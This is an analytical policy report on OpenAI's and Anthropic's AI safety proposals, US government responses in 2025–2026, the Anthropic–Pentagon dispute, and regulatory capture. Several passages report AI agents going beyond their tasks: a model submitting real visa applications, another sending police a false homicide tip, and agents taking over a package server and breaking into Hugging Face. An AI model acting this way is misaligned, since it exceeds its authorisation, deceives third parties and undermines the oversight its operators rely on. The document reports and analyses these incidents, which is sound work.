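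In 2015, Congress created a narrow antitrust exemption for a similar purpose. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act lets companies exchange data about cyber threats, but it does not cover most of what AI developers might want to discuss, such as signs that a model is deceiving its testers or how long to wait before using the model.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about the problem for its *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies could use an exemption for safety talks to delay a competitor's product or protect their profits, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish such talks from genuine safety work.

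The Justice Department can issue guidance saying that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but private customers can still sue, so guidance would not have prevented the September lawsuit. A better compromise might be a temporary antitrust exemption for a short list of subjects, with a government official present at every meeting. That would protect the discussions Amodei wanted while making it harder for the companies to discuss prices or divide up customers.

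### The government as a customer

Both companies asked the White House to buy AI on a very large scale. Anthropic wanted the administration to identify every case where federal employees processed text, images, audio or video, and to add AI wherever appropriate. It suggested that the president's budget include money for "substantial AI acquisitions". Its civilian examples included processing tax returns and reducing backlogs at the Social Security Administration. It also wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to use "the full extent of their existing authorities" to speed up AI research and procurement.

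OpenAI called federal adoption of AI "unacceptably low" and focused on the approvals that vendors need. FedRAMP, the program that checks the security of cloud services, took 12 to 18 months to approve a product, compared with one to three months for commercial customers. OpenAI proposed a faster approval process and possibly a temporary waiver, which it thought could give agencies new AI services about a year earlier.

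Some of OpenAI's suggested criteria for the faster path would have suited OpenAI very well. They included being incorporated in the US and having developed a model that ranked in the top 20 on a recognized test, such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. MMLU scores don't measure whether a vendor will keep government data safe, but OpenAI's other criteria did address that, for example by requiring a recent test in which outsiders tried to break into the vendor's systems.

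OpenAI also wanted the government to pay for custom models trained on classified data, for work such as satellite image analysis or classified nuclear tasks. Developers would need facility clearances, which could take a year or longer, so OpenAI asked the government to process them faster.

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed barring unevaluated frontier systems from government devices. In sensitive settings, agencies would also refuse to buy other companies' products that relied on an unevaluated model. Evaluators would assess the whole system, including its safeguards, not just the underlying model.

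This is a sensible rule for the buyer. It would also benefit OpenAI, because OpenAI had been giving government testers access to its models since 2024. Selling to the government could become harder for a developer without a testing agreement, such as Meta in June 2026, and for a small company that had built its product on a downloadable model nobody had evaluated.

### Anthropic's two limits on military use

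Developers that sold to the government gave it leverage over them, and this soon affected Anthropic. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the best account of Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The court described most of the events as undisputed.

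Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's rules for military customers were looser than those for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

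That fall, the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He objected to surveillance partly because AI made it possible to monitor Americans in ways that legislators had not anticipated, so a use could be legal and still wrong. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

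On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the department would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert military systems, and would stop it from working with the government or anyone affiliated with the department. Or the department might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

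These threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is too important to do without. The second threat also relied on an act that the industry had wanted the government to use on its behalf. A year earlier, OpenAI had asked the government to use it to give data centers priority for turbines and transformers.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but gave departments that depended on it six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that period. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

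### The department's case

The department argued that it could not let a supplier control how it fought. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The court noted that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He argued that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during an operation, and that the company had become increasingly hostile in the press.

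Michael later gave two examples. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military was using the company's technology in an operation. Amodei had told the department, before it took action, that Anthropic did not object to that use.

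The first example is a serious concern, since the military should not have to call a vendor during a battle. But the fear that Anthropic could sabotage Claude is not well supported. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that once it had supplied a model, it could not change the model, shut it down or see what the military asked it. The two limits existed only in the contract, so if the department had broken them, Anthropic could have complained or perhaps sued, but Claude would have kept working.

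Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made the department's case more carefully. He argued that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason to choose a different supplier, but a much weaker one to forbid defense contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

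The government's behavior also suggests that it did not see Anthropic as a saboteur. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." In April, the NSA began using Anthropic's new Mythos model, according to news reports the court cited.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Congress had assigned cases under one of them to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

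| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 3 | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk under both laws. |
| March 26 | Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocks the measures before her. |
| April 8 | The D.C. appeals court refuses to suspend the other designation. |
| August 27 | Lin rules for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. |
| September 25 | The D.C. appeals court rules for the department, 2–1. |
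| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case. |

Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it, had denied the company a fair process, and had no authority to order defense contractors to boycott Anthropic. She did not require the department to become a customer again, and had already written in her March order that it could lawfully switch to other AI providers (Lin, 2026).

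The appeals court considered whether a supplier must intend harm to count as a risk under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority thought it need not. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, whatever the motive. On that reading, a supplier that openly limits how customers use its product can be a supply chain risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception.

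CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so it was not neutral, but its main concern is reasonable. Nearly every software license restricts what the customer may do, so the majority's reading could let the department treat an ordinary contract dispute as a security threat. The majority's defenders can reply that judges are poorly placed to second-guess the military about its own equipment. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court had in April contrasted a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company with judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict.

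The rulings concern different laws, so the department could exclude Anthropic under one even though Lin had struck down the company's designation under the other. They conflict more directly on the Constitution, since Lin found unconstitutional retaliation and the appeals court found that Hegseth had stayed within constitutional limits. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

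Without waiting for the courts, the department was preparing by September 11 to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Anthropic had told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### OpenAI's agreement with the department

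Hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the military. Altman said the agreement reflected two of OpenAI's principles: a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. These sound almost the same as Anthropic's limits, but the Pentagon accepted them from OpenAI and not from Anthropic.

OpenAI probably relied more on existing law. Altman said the department already reflected both principles in its laws and policies. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that applied even to uses the law allowed. The difference matters most for surveillance, because Amodei complained that the law had not kept up with AI. If he was right, a limit that follows the law would permit some of the surveillance he feared.

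In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater". He was not impartial, since Anthropic had just lost the business to OpenAI. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), published in August, stated that the company does not and should not oversee the government, and that elected officials and public institutions should do so with better tools. OpenAI promised $5 million over the following year in training, technical support and credits for its products. It also planned to help oversight bodies test software for reconstructing how AI had contributed to a government decision, including the officials' questions, the model's answers and the other tools it used.

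A good democratic argument for this position is that voters can remove officials who abuse surveillance powers, but not the chief executive of an AI company. In its 2025 letter to the White House, OpenAI listed preventing governments from using AI to control their citizens as a principle of democratic AI, but its August plan left the government itself to enforce that principle.

The plan offers a small sum, and its credits for OpenAI's products could make overseers dependent on a company whose models they are supposed to scrutinize. OpenAI partly addressed this risk by promising tools that would work with other companies' models "where feasible", and by leaving the evidence and findings under the overseers' control. Inspectors would also usually find an abuse only after it had happened.

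Still, OpenAI's plan addresses a weakness in Anthropic's approach. Anthropic prohibited two uses but could not see whether the military was respecting the prohibition. An inspector with the records OpenAI proposed could check, but could object only to uses that broke the law or the department's own rules. A contract that combined Anthropic's two limits with such an inspector would therefore protect people better than either would alone. The public might still not hear about a violation, because under OpenAI's plan only authorized government officials would receive the inspector's findings.

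## Which of these requests did governments meet?

By early December 2026 the US government had met many of the developers' requests for voluntary cooperation but almost none that needed an act of Congress. CAISI was testing models from most of the leading companies. The White House had ordered a clearinghouse for software flaws and told developers to report incidents immediately. But no federal law made CAISI permanent, required companies to submit models for testing or gave an agency new power to block a release.

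### The AI Action Plan

The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, four months after the companies wrote to the White House. The plan's proposals on evaluation closely matched their letters. CAISI would test frontier models for national security risks in partnership with developers, and would check foreign models for back doors, as OpenAI had suggested. The plan also recommended recruiting AI researchers into CAISI and the security agencies.

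The plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) under the Department of Homeland Security. Anthropic had asked for a channel between AI developers and the intelligence agencies, also modeled on ISACs. The AI-ISAC was instead meant for critical infrastructure industries, such as electricity and banking, so it would be less useful for warning AI companies which foreign spies were targeting their models.

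The plan went further on incident response than the letters, which had concentrated on threat intelligence and testing. It called for agencies to add AI to their existing incident-response doctrine, CISA to revise its playbooks, and NIST to work with industry on standards and portable equipment for response teams. It attached no deadlines or money to these provisions. Ten months later, in May 2026, two officials from NIST and CAISI were still defining the task in a presentation subtitled "Sketching the Problem Space" (Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*).

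Anthropic said many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission, but it was most specific about infrastructure and federal adoption of AI, which have little to do with emergencies. Anthropic also welcomed the plan's support for CAISI's testing. The plan did not require developers to publish their safety practices, which Anthropic still wanted.

### Executive Order 14409

The next major step was an executive order on advanced AI, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. He had turned down an earlier version on May 21 because he worried that it could make the US lose ground to China, according to THE Journal's *White House Issues New AI Security Framework* (2026). Your AI Reference (2026), a less established source, reported that the May draft gave the government 90 days to review a model. The signed order allowed 30 days at most.

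The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a review in three steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking, and decide what result should count as dangerous.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, designates the models that reach that threshold as "covered frontier models".
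3. Developers may volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". They choose those partners together with the government.

Under the text, the 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, although news reports often described them as ending at public release. If a developer planned to give a model to its partners on September 1 and to the public on October 1, the government could have it from August 2, 60 days before the public. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would also meet the terms.

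Only the third step is voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that a developer cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment and may never learn the result. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stressed that an intelligence agency, not a civilian body such as NIST, would make the designation. OpenAI had wanted CAISI to lead.

The order covers only hacking, which is its largest gap. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at cyberattacks would not be a covered frontier model. Both companies had asked for tests for biological and other weapons risks. CAISI can still look for those risks under its own agreements with developers.

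Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gave companies only limited reassurance, because the ban applies only to that section and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its existing powers against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. It is unclear what the finished version contained or which developers joined, and the order did not require the agencies to disclose either. By September the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before UK AISI tested them, which suggests that some review arrangement existed.

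### The vulnerability clearinghouse

The order also told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that reported flaws were real, and decide which to fix first. For example, if three companies' models all find the same flaw in a program that hospitals use, the program's maker should receive one confirmed report rather than three unconfirmed ones.

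The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives July 2 as the deadline for forming the clearinghouse. The White House announced the launch about two weeks late, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The clearinghouse resembles Anthropic's proposal for handling large numbers of AI-discovered flaws, but the order provided no new money and set none of the volume and speed targets Anthropic wanted.

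A clearinghouse for flaws also does little to identify attackers, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI requested classified channels in 2025. A separate program comes much closer to those requests. Axios reported that agencies had until October to create a partnership for frontier companies and national security agencies to share threat intelligence, test models together and secure advanced AI systems. It is unclear whether they met the deadline.

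### Who checks the September accord?

The voluntary accord that company leaders signed at the White House on September 29 is one page long. It has four layers of control: the outside audits, the board committee, an internal team to make sure the controls work, and monitoring of models during training and deployment (Singh, 2026, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*). The monitoring covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and is supposed to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had done so that summer. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia signed alongside the leaders of the five AI developers.

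The accord gave no dates, but the six companies agreed to some on December 3, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31 each would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each would have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene its board committee. No date was set for the auditors to finish their work.

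Auditing under the accord is much weaker than under Anthropic's June proposal, which would have evaluators publish their own reviews. The accord's auditors report to the company's board and may check the company against standards the company wrote. A government working group on the accord, run by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, could ask to see the results, but nothing in the accord requires a company to hand them over.

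Rugaber and colleagues noted that companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. They also quoted Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thought only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks. Still, the accord turned scattered promises into a common list and brought in Meta, which had been slow to accept government testing.

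The accord may also matter in court. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that on December 3 the Justice Department published guidance on companies' use of AI, which cited the accord's call for rigorous internal controls. Prosecutors could therefore ask a company under investigation why it lacked such controls. But the department also wrote that it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI, so it would probably get involved only after a suspected crime.

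### The government's demand for incident reports

None of the accord's four layers involved reporting incidents to the government. The White House demanded such reports ten days later, after Anthropic disclosed strange behavior by its models. Anthropic had asked one model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Another model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

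The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump had just created, responded. Its leaders told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and fix any harm, and said this was "not optional". But their statement cited no law that required it, and *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) noted that the statement did not make clear what penalties a company would face for failing to disclose an incident.

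Even a strict rule of this kind would not have produced a fast report from Philadelphia, because most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. The model sent it in July, and Anthropic detected it in late September and contacted the police in early October.

On October 16, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and so compromises the controls its operator uses to limit the task or preserve human oversight. The definition applies even if the agent affects nobody outside the company. It excludes cases where an outsider caused the behavior, for example by hiding instructions in a web page the agent read.

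This definition is better than the ones OpenAI and Anthropic had proposed in June. It clearly covers unreleased models, and it would cover the takeover of OpenAI's own package server by its agents in July, before they reached Hugging Face. The guidance also defines near misses and gives companies a way to report them to the three agencies. It recommends good practices, though companies can ignore them: preserving evidence, keeping logs that an agent cannot alter, and finding the root cause before restarting a system.

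Candid reports will be hard to get. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memo argued that Anthropic was a security risk, is in charge of designing the system through which Anthropic would report its failures. He helps lead the task force with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, an agency that can investigate companies for deceiving consumers. This arrangement combines information sharing and enforcement, two functions that the electricity industry keeps separate.

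The task force seems to have recognized the problem. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, it urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. This would resemble the protection OpenAI wanted for shared information in 2025. But federal agencies cannot promise that a victim won't sue or that a state attorney general won't use the report.

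### What CAISI has to work with

The administration preserved the AI Safety Institute, as Anthropic had asked, but renamed it CAISI. By May 2026, CAISI had agreements with five leading developers, and these agreements allow the classified testing that Anthropic had also wanted.

CAISI's resources have not kept pace with its work. Its last known annual budget, $10 million to $20 million for fiscal 2025, was at most about a third of what Egan and colleagues recommended and a fifth of what the draft House bill implied. OpenAI's blueprint did not name a budget, but mandatory evaluation of every major model would require far more people than CAISI appears to have, though its current headcount is unclear.

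Congress has also not established CAISI in law, so the Commerce Department can reorganize it without congressional approval. A statute would make it harder for a later administration to dismantle CAISI, though the White House could still influence its work.

### Where legislation stood

As of early December, Congress had not enacted the main parts of either company's June framework. The bills under discussion addressed pieces of the problem. The AI Kill Switch Act would require some incident reports, a draft House bill would fund CAISI, and a bill that a House committee advanced in April would identify foreign companies that copy American models. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

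According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), officials did not discuss any new laws or rules at the White House task force's first formal meeting, on October 15, 2026. They asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, on biosecurity, and on control of AI models (*White House’s AI task force gets to work*, Gold, 2026). The task force has 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to decide how government should handle AI.

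The administration might still support legislation after that, since the accord left room for it. But Trump promised never to stifle the technology's growth on the day he signed the accord. The accord's steps include neither the power to block a model, which Anthropic wants, nor mandatory CAISI evaluation, which OpenAI wants.

### Britain and international agreements

Britain has come closer than the US to building the kind of testing body the companies described. UK AISI has more than four times the budget of its US counterpart, CAISI, but its money and expertise did not prevent it from losing access to Mythos 5.1 in September.

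On November 30, Andy Burnham proposed a global pact he called the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. The choice of the G20 matters because China is a member, whereas OpenAI's June blueprint proposed coordinated responses to incidents only among democracies. G20 members have not agreed to the compact, which so far is a set of principles with no inspectors or penalties.

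The US and China made a more limited agreement in September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. The channel could be useful if an escaped model spread to servers in both countries. A few days later, Trump told reporters that he had not wanted to do anything because the US was ahead.

### Matching requests to results

When a government did what a company asked, the request was not necessarily the reason. Trump signed the June order the same day OpenAI published its blueprint and eight days before Anthropic published its framework, so neither document can have led to it. Officials may, however, have heard the same ideas in private. The demand for incident reports followed embarrassing failures that probably influenced the White House more than any policy paper. The agencies also had their own reasons to want better information about AI.

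In the table, "built" means the government has done most of what the company asked. "Partly built" means something exists but lacks an important part, such as legal force or funding. "Promised" means officials or companies have committed to the measure, but it is not known to be working. "Not built" means no such program or law is known. The results are for the US government unless the table names another.

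| Request | Asker | Result | Date of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the AI Safety Institute | Anthropic, 2025 | **Built:** continued as CAISI | June 2025 |
| Voluntary government testing | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | **Built:** CAISI agreements with five developers | August 2024 to May 2026 |
| Classified testing | Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | **Partly built:** CAISI agreements allow it; NSA tests cover only hacking | May and June 2026 |
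| Classified threat-intelligence channels | Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | **Promised:** partnership program with security agencies | Due October 2026 |
| Faster handling of AI-discovered flaws | Anthropic, 2026 | **Partly built:** clearinghouse, without the capacity Anthropic wanted | July 2026 |
| Warnings about companies copying models | Anthropic, 2026 | **Partly built:** public warning from the NSA, CISA and FBI | September 2026 |
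| Legal duty to report critical incidents | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | **Partly built:** voluntary guidance and a demand with no stated penalty | October 2026 |
| Independent evaluators | Anthropic, 2026 | **Promised:** company-hired auditors, with no duty to publish | Due December 31, 2026 |
| International coordination in a crisis | OpenAI, 2026 | **Promised:** US–China incident channel; Britain's planned compact | September and November 2026 |
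| Permanent, well-funded CAISI | OpenAI, 2026 | **Not built** | None |
| Mandatory CAISI evaluation before release | OpenAI, 2026 | **Not built** | None |
| Shared model-containment playbooks | OpenAI, 2026 | **Not built:** October guidance covers only companies' own responses | None |
| Stockpiles and drills for AI-assisted biological attacks | Anthropic, 2026 | **Not built** | None |
| New power to block a release or training run | Anthropic, 2026 | **Not built** in the US; the EU can order a model's withdrawal | August 2026, in the EU |

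## How far do commercial interests explain what developers supported and opposed?

Commercial interests explain most of what OpenAI and Anthropic requested in 2025. They mostly asked for help that would protect their property, bring them government business or cost them nothing. Commercial interests explain less of what Anthropic supported in 2026, which included fines tied to its revenue and a government power to block its models. Growing evidence of danger and a worsening public mood could also explain the later changes, and it is often impossible to tell the three explanations apart from the public record.

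### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What a developer should support | When its position should change |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Rules that cost it little, hurt its rivals more or bring it business | When its market position changes |
| Evidence of danger | Measures against the dangers it has seen, even expensive ones | After alarming test results or incidents |
| Politics and public opinion | Whatever the administration or the public currently favors | After elections, scandals and shifts in opinion |

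A developer would have commercial, safety and political reasons to want a bigger CAISI. Taxpayers would pay for it, it would help find dangerous abilities, and almost nobody campaigns against it. Reporting distillation also serves both profit and safety.

Developers' positions in the summer of 2026 are hard to interpret for the same reason. The Hugging Face attack was evidence of danger, but it also embarrassed OpenAI and made regulation more likely. The most informative cases are those in which a company supported something expensive or unpopular, or opposed something that would have made its models safer.

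### Where self-interest fits best

In their 2025 letters, both companies wanted the government to warn them about spies, speed up their security clearances and buy much more AI. They described the benefits they wanted in much more detail than the duties they would accept. The threats were real, and a stolen model could harm people as well as reduce profits, but concern about danger does not explain this difference in detail.

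OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint had a similar imbalance. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the blueprint specified preemption of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors on which the rest of the plan depended. OpenAI would benefit from preemption but be constrained by the other parts. It could reasonably leave some technical details to the government, but it employs many of the people best able to suggest them.

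OpenAI also opposed state rules that resembled its own proposals. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. A year later OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which did not go as far as licensing. In 2025 it offered the federal government voluntary testing while seeking relief from state rules on the same risks. OpenAI said these rules should be federal. That position is coherent, but it was also convenient, since California was much closer than Congress to passing a law.

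The state laws that developers endorsed were often easy for them to comply with. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits of whether AI companies follow their own safety policies. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* pointed out that the law covers only the very largest developers, and took OpenAI's and Anthropic's endorsements as a sign that they did not expect compliance to be burdensome.

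When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it argued that without the law, competition would tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. This is a good public reason for the law, and also a good commercial one for a company that already publishes safety reports, because the law makes its rivals bear the same cost.

### Where it fits worst

The fines Anthropic proposed would cost it more than most of its rivals. The company was earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). A hypothetical fine of 1% of revenue would be $650 million for Anthropic and $5 million for a company with $500 million in revenue.

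The power to block a model would also mainly affect the leading companies, since their models would be the first to reach dangerous abilities. A company that cared only about profit would be unlikely to volunteer for this unless it thought the law would never pass.

Because of that exception, Anthropic's support for blocking powers is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it would be if Congress were about to vote. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that President Trump had dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX". If a law would cost a company $1 billion but has only a 5% chance of passing, supporting it has an expected cost of $50 million, while any benefit to the company's reputation arrives immediately.

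The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei proposed may also hurt a leading company less than it seems. If one developer is three months ahead of another and both have to wait 90 days, the first is still three months ahead. It also has less reason to fear that its rival will use a new model to overtake it. The leader would lose ground mainly to companies too far behind the frontier for the rule to cover.

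Anthropic's own actions are better evidence because they cost money whatever Congress does. It delayed training its next model, and it refused to drop its two limits on military use despite the threat to its government business. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Anthropic may recover some of these losses by attracting recruits and customers, but it had no assurance that goodwill would make up for the billions it said it could lose in the military dispute.

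Evidence of danger cannot fully explain the developers' positions either. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could see many of the same incidents and test results, but they are not known to have asked the US government for incident reporting or a power to block models. OpenAI did not propose a specific duty to report to the government even after its own agents broke into Hugging Face.

Prior beliefs probably explain part of the difference. Amodei was working on AI risks in 2016, years before Anthropic existed, and people who already worry about a danger tend to react more strongly to new signs of it.

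### How much did OpenAI's endorsements cost it?

OpenAI changed its position on some of the four California bills in September 2026. Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities but did not say which bills the company had reconsidered.

Three of the four bills mainly regulate other organizations:

- **SB 813** sets up a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks.
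- **AB 1405** sets registration, independence and transparency rules for AI auditors.
- **AB 1864** requires companies that make DNA to order, and manufacturers of benchtop DNA-making machines, to follow federal screening standards.
- **SB 1119** requires age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that children and teenagers use.

Only SB 1119 would clearly place substantial duties on a chatbot company like OpenAI, and Lehane noted that the bill built on protections OpenAI already had in its products. OpenAI therefore gave up little by making the endorsements, which came too late to help win the votes.

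The jump in capabilities plausibly explains support for screening DNA orders or assessing models, because more capable models make both more urgent. It has much less to do with OpenAI's endorsement of parental controls. Kahn noted that OpenAI was facing legal scrutiny over how ChatGPT treated young people, so politics is a better explanation.

Still, the change has some value as evidence, because OpenAI could have stayed silent and let the governor decide. Its support for SB 813 is especially informative. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal system of independent assessment but supported a state one until Congress acted, whereas in 2024 it had opposed a state bill partly because it preferred federal rules.

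### David Sacks's capture argument

Regulatory capture occurs when regulated companies shape rules to serve themselves, for example by burdening their rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he thought was hurting startups. The Decoder linked the accusation to Anthropic's support for SB 53 and reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, found the attack "perplexing". Clark argued that simple national standards could protect smaller companies.

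Sacks explained the economics more clearly after Amodei's November 2026 essay. According to VandeHei and Allen, he called the proposed requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". Such costs are about the same for every company, so they take a larger share of a small company's revenue.

The costs in the table are all hypothetical. One case assumes that testing, audits and reports cost every covered developer $20 million a year. Another assumes $100 million, because Anthropic also wanted developers to secure their systems against well-resourced foreign governments, which could make the real figure much higher.

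| Annual revenue | Share taken by a $20 million cost | Share taken by a $100 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 4% | 20% |
| $5 billion | 0.4% | 2% |
| $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.2% |

At $20 million, the smallest company pays 100 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest company does. If the smallest company's profit margin is 10%, the rules cost it 40% of its profit.

So Sacks is right about how fixed costs work. Whether they would protect Anthropic from startups depends on which companies have to pay them.

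### Do Anthropic's thresholds exempt startups?

Anthropic proposed two conditions for coverage, both of which a company would have to meet:

1. It has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing.
2. It earns more than $500 million a year in AI-related revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

The second condition exempts nearly every startup. A company with $100 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would not have to comply, however large its models were. According to Kahn, Amodei told critics that Anthropic tried hard to make proposals that slowed frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors". These thresholds support his claim.

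Sacks's objection to the first condition is more serious. In October he wrote that an Anthropic-written bill circulating in Congress would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", though some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He estimated that the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations was about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ operations of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

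The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had made a related argument against SB 1047. In its *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, Midha predicted that better algorithms and cheaper computing would soon bring many more models within a fixed threshold's scope or give smaller ones the same abilities. The trend is real, and a fixed threshold will cover more companies each year unless someone updates it.

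But the revenue and research tests would limit the damage if the bill kept them. It is unclear whether the October draft did. If the draft used only the computing threshold, Sacks's warning would be much more persuasive.

Raising the threshold could also exempt Anthropic itself. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer. He thought public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. If he is right, the frontier is closer to Anthropic's proposed threshold than Sacks assumed, and a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss some of the models that most need testing.

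Sacks and Andreessen Horowitz also have commercial interests. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups that hope to grow too large to qualify for any exemption. Their argument may still be right, but it deserves the same scrutiny as Anthropic's.

### Who would suffer most just above the line?

The hardest-hit company would be one that had just passed $500 million in revenue but was still losing money or barely breaking even. In the illustration, a company pays nothing if its revenue is $499 million and $20 million if its revenue is $501 million. A company near the threshold might hold back its growth to stay exempt, or sell itself to a larger company that already had a compliance department.

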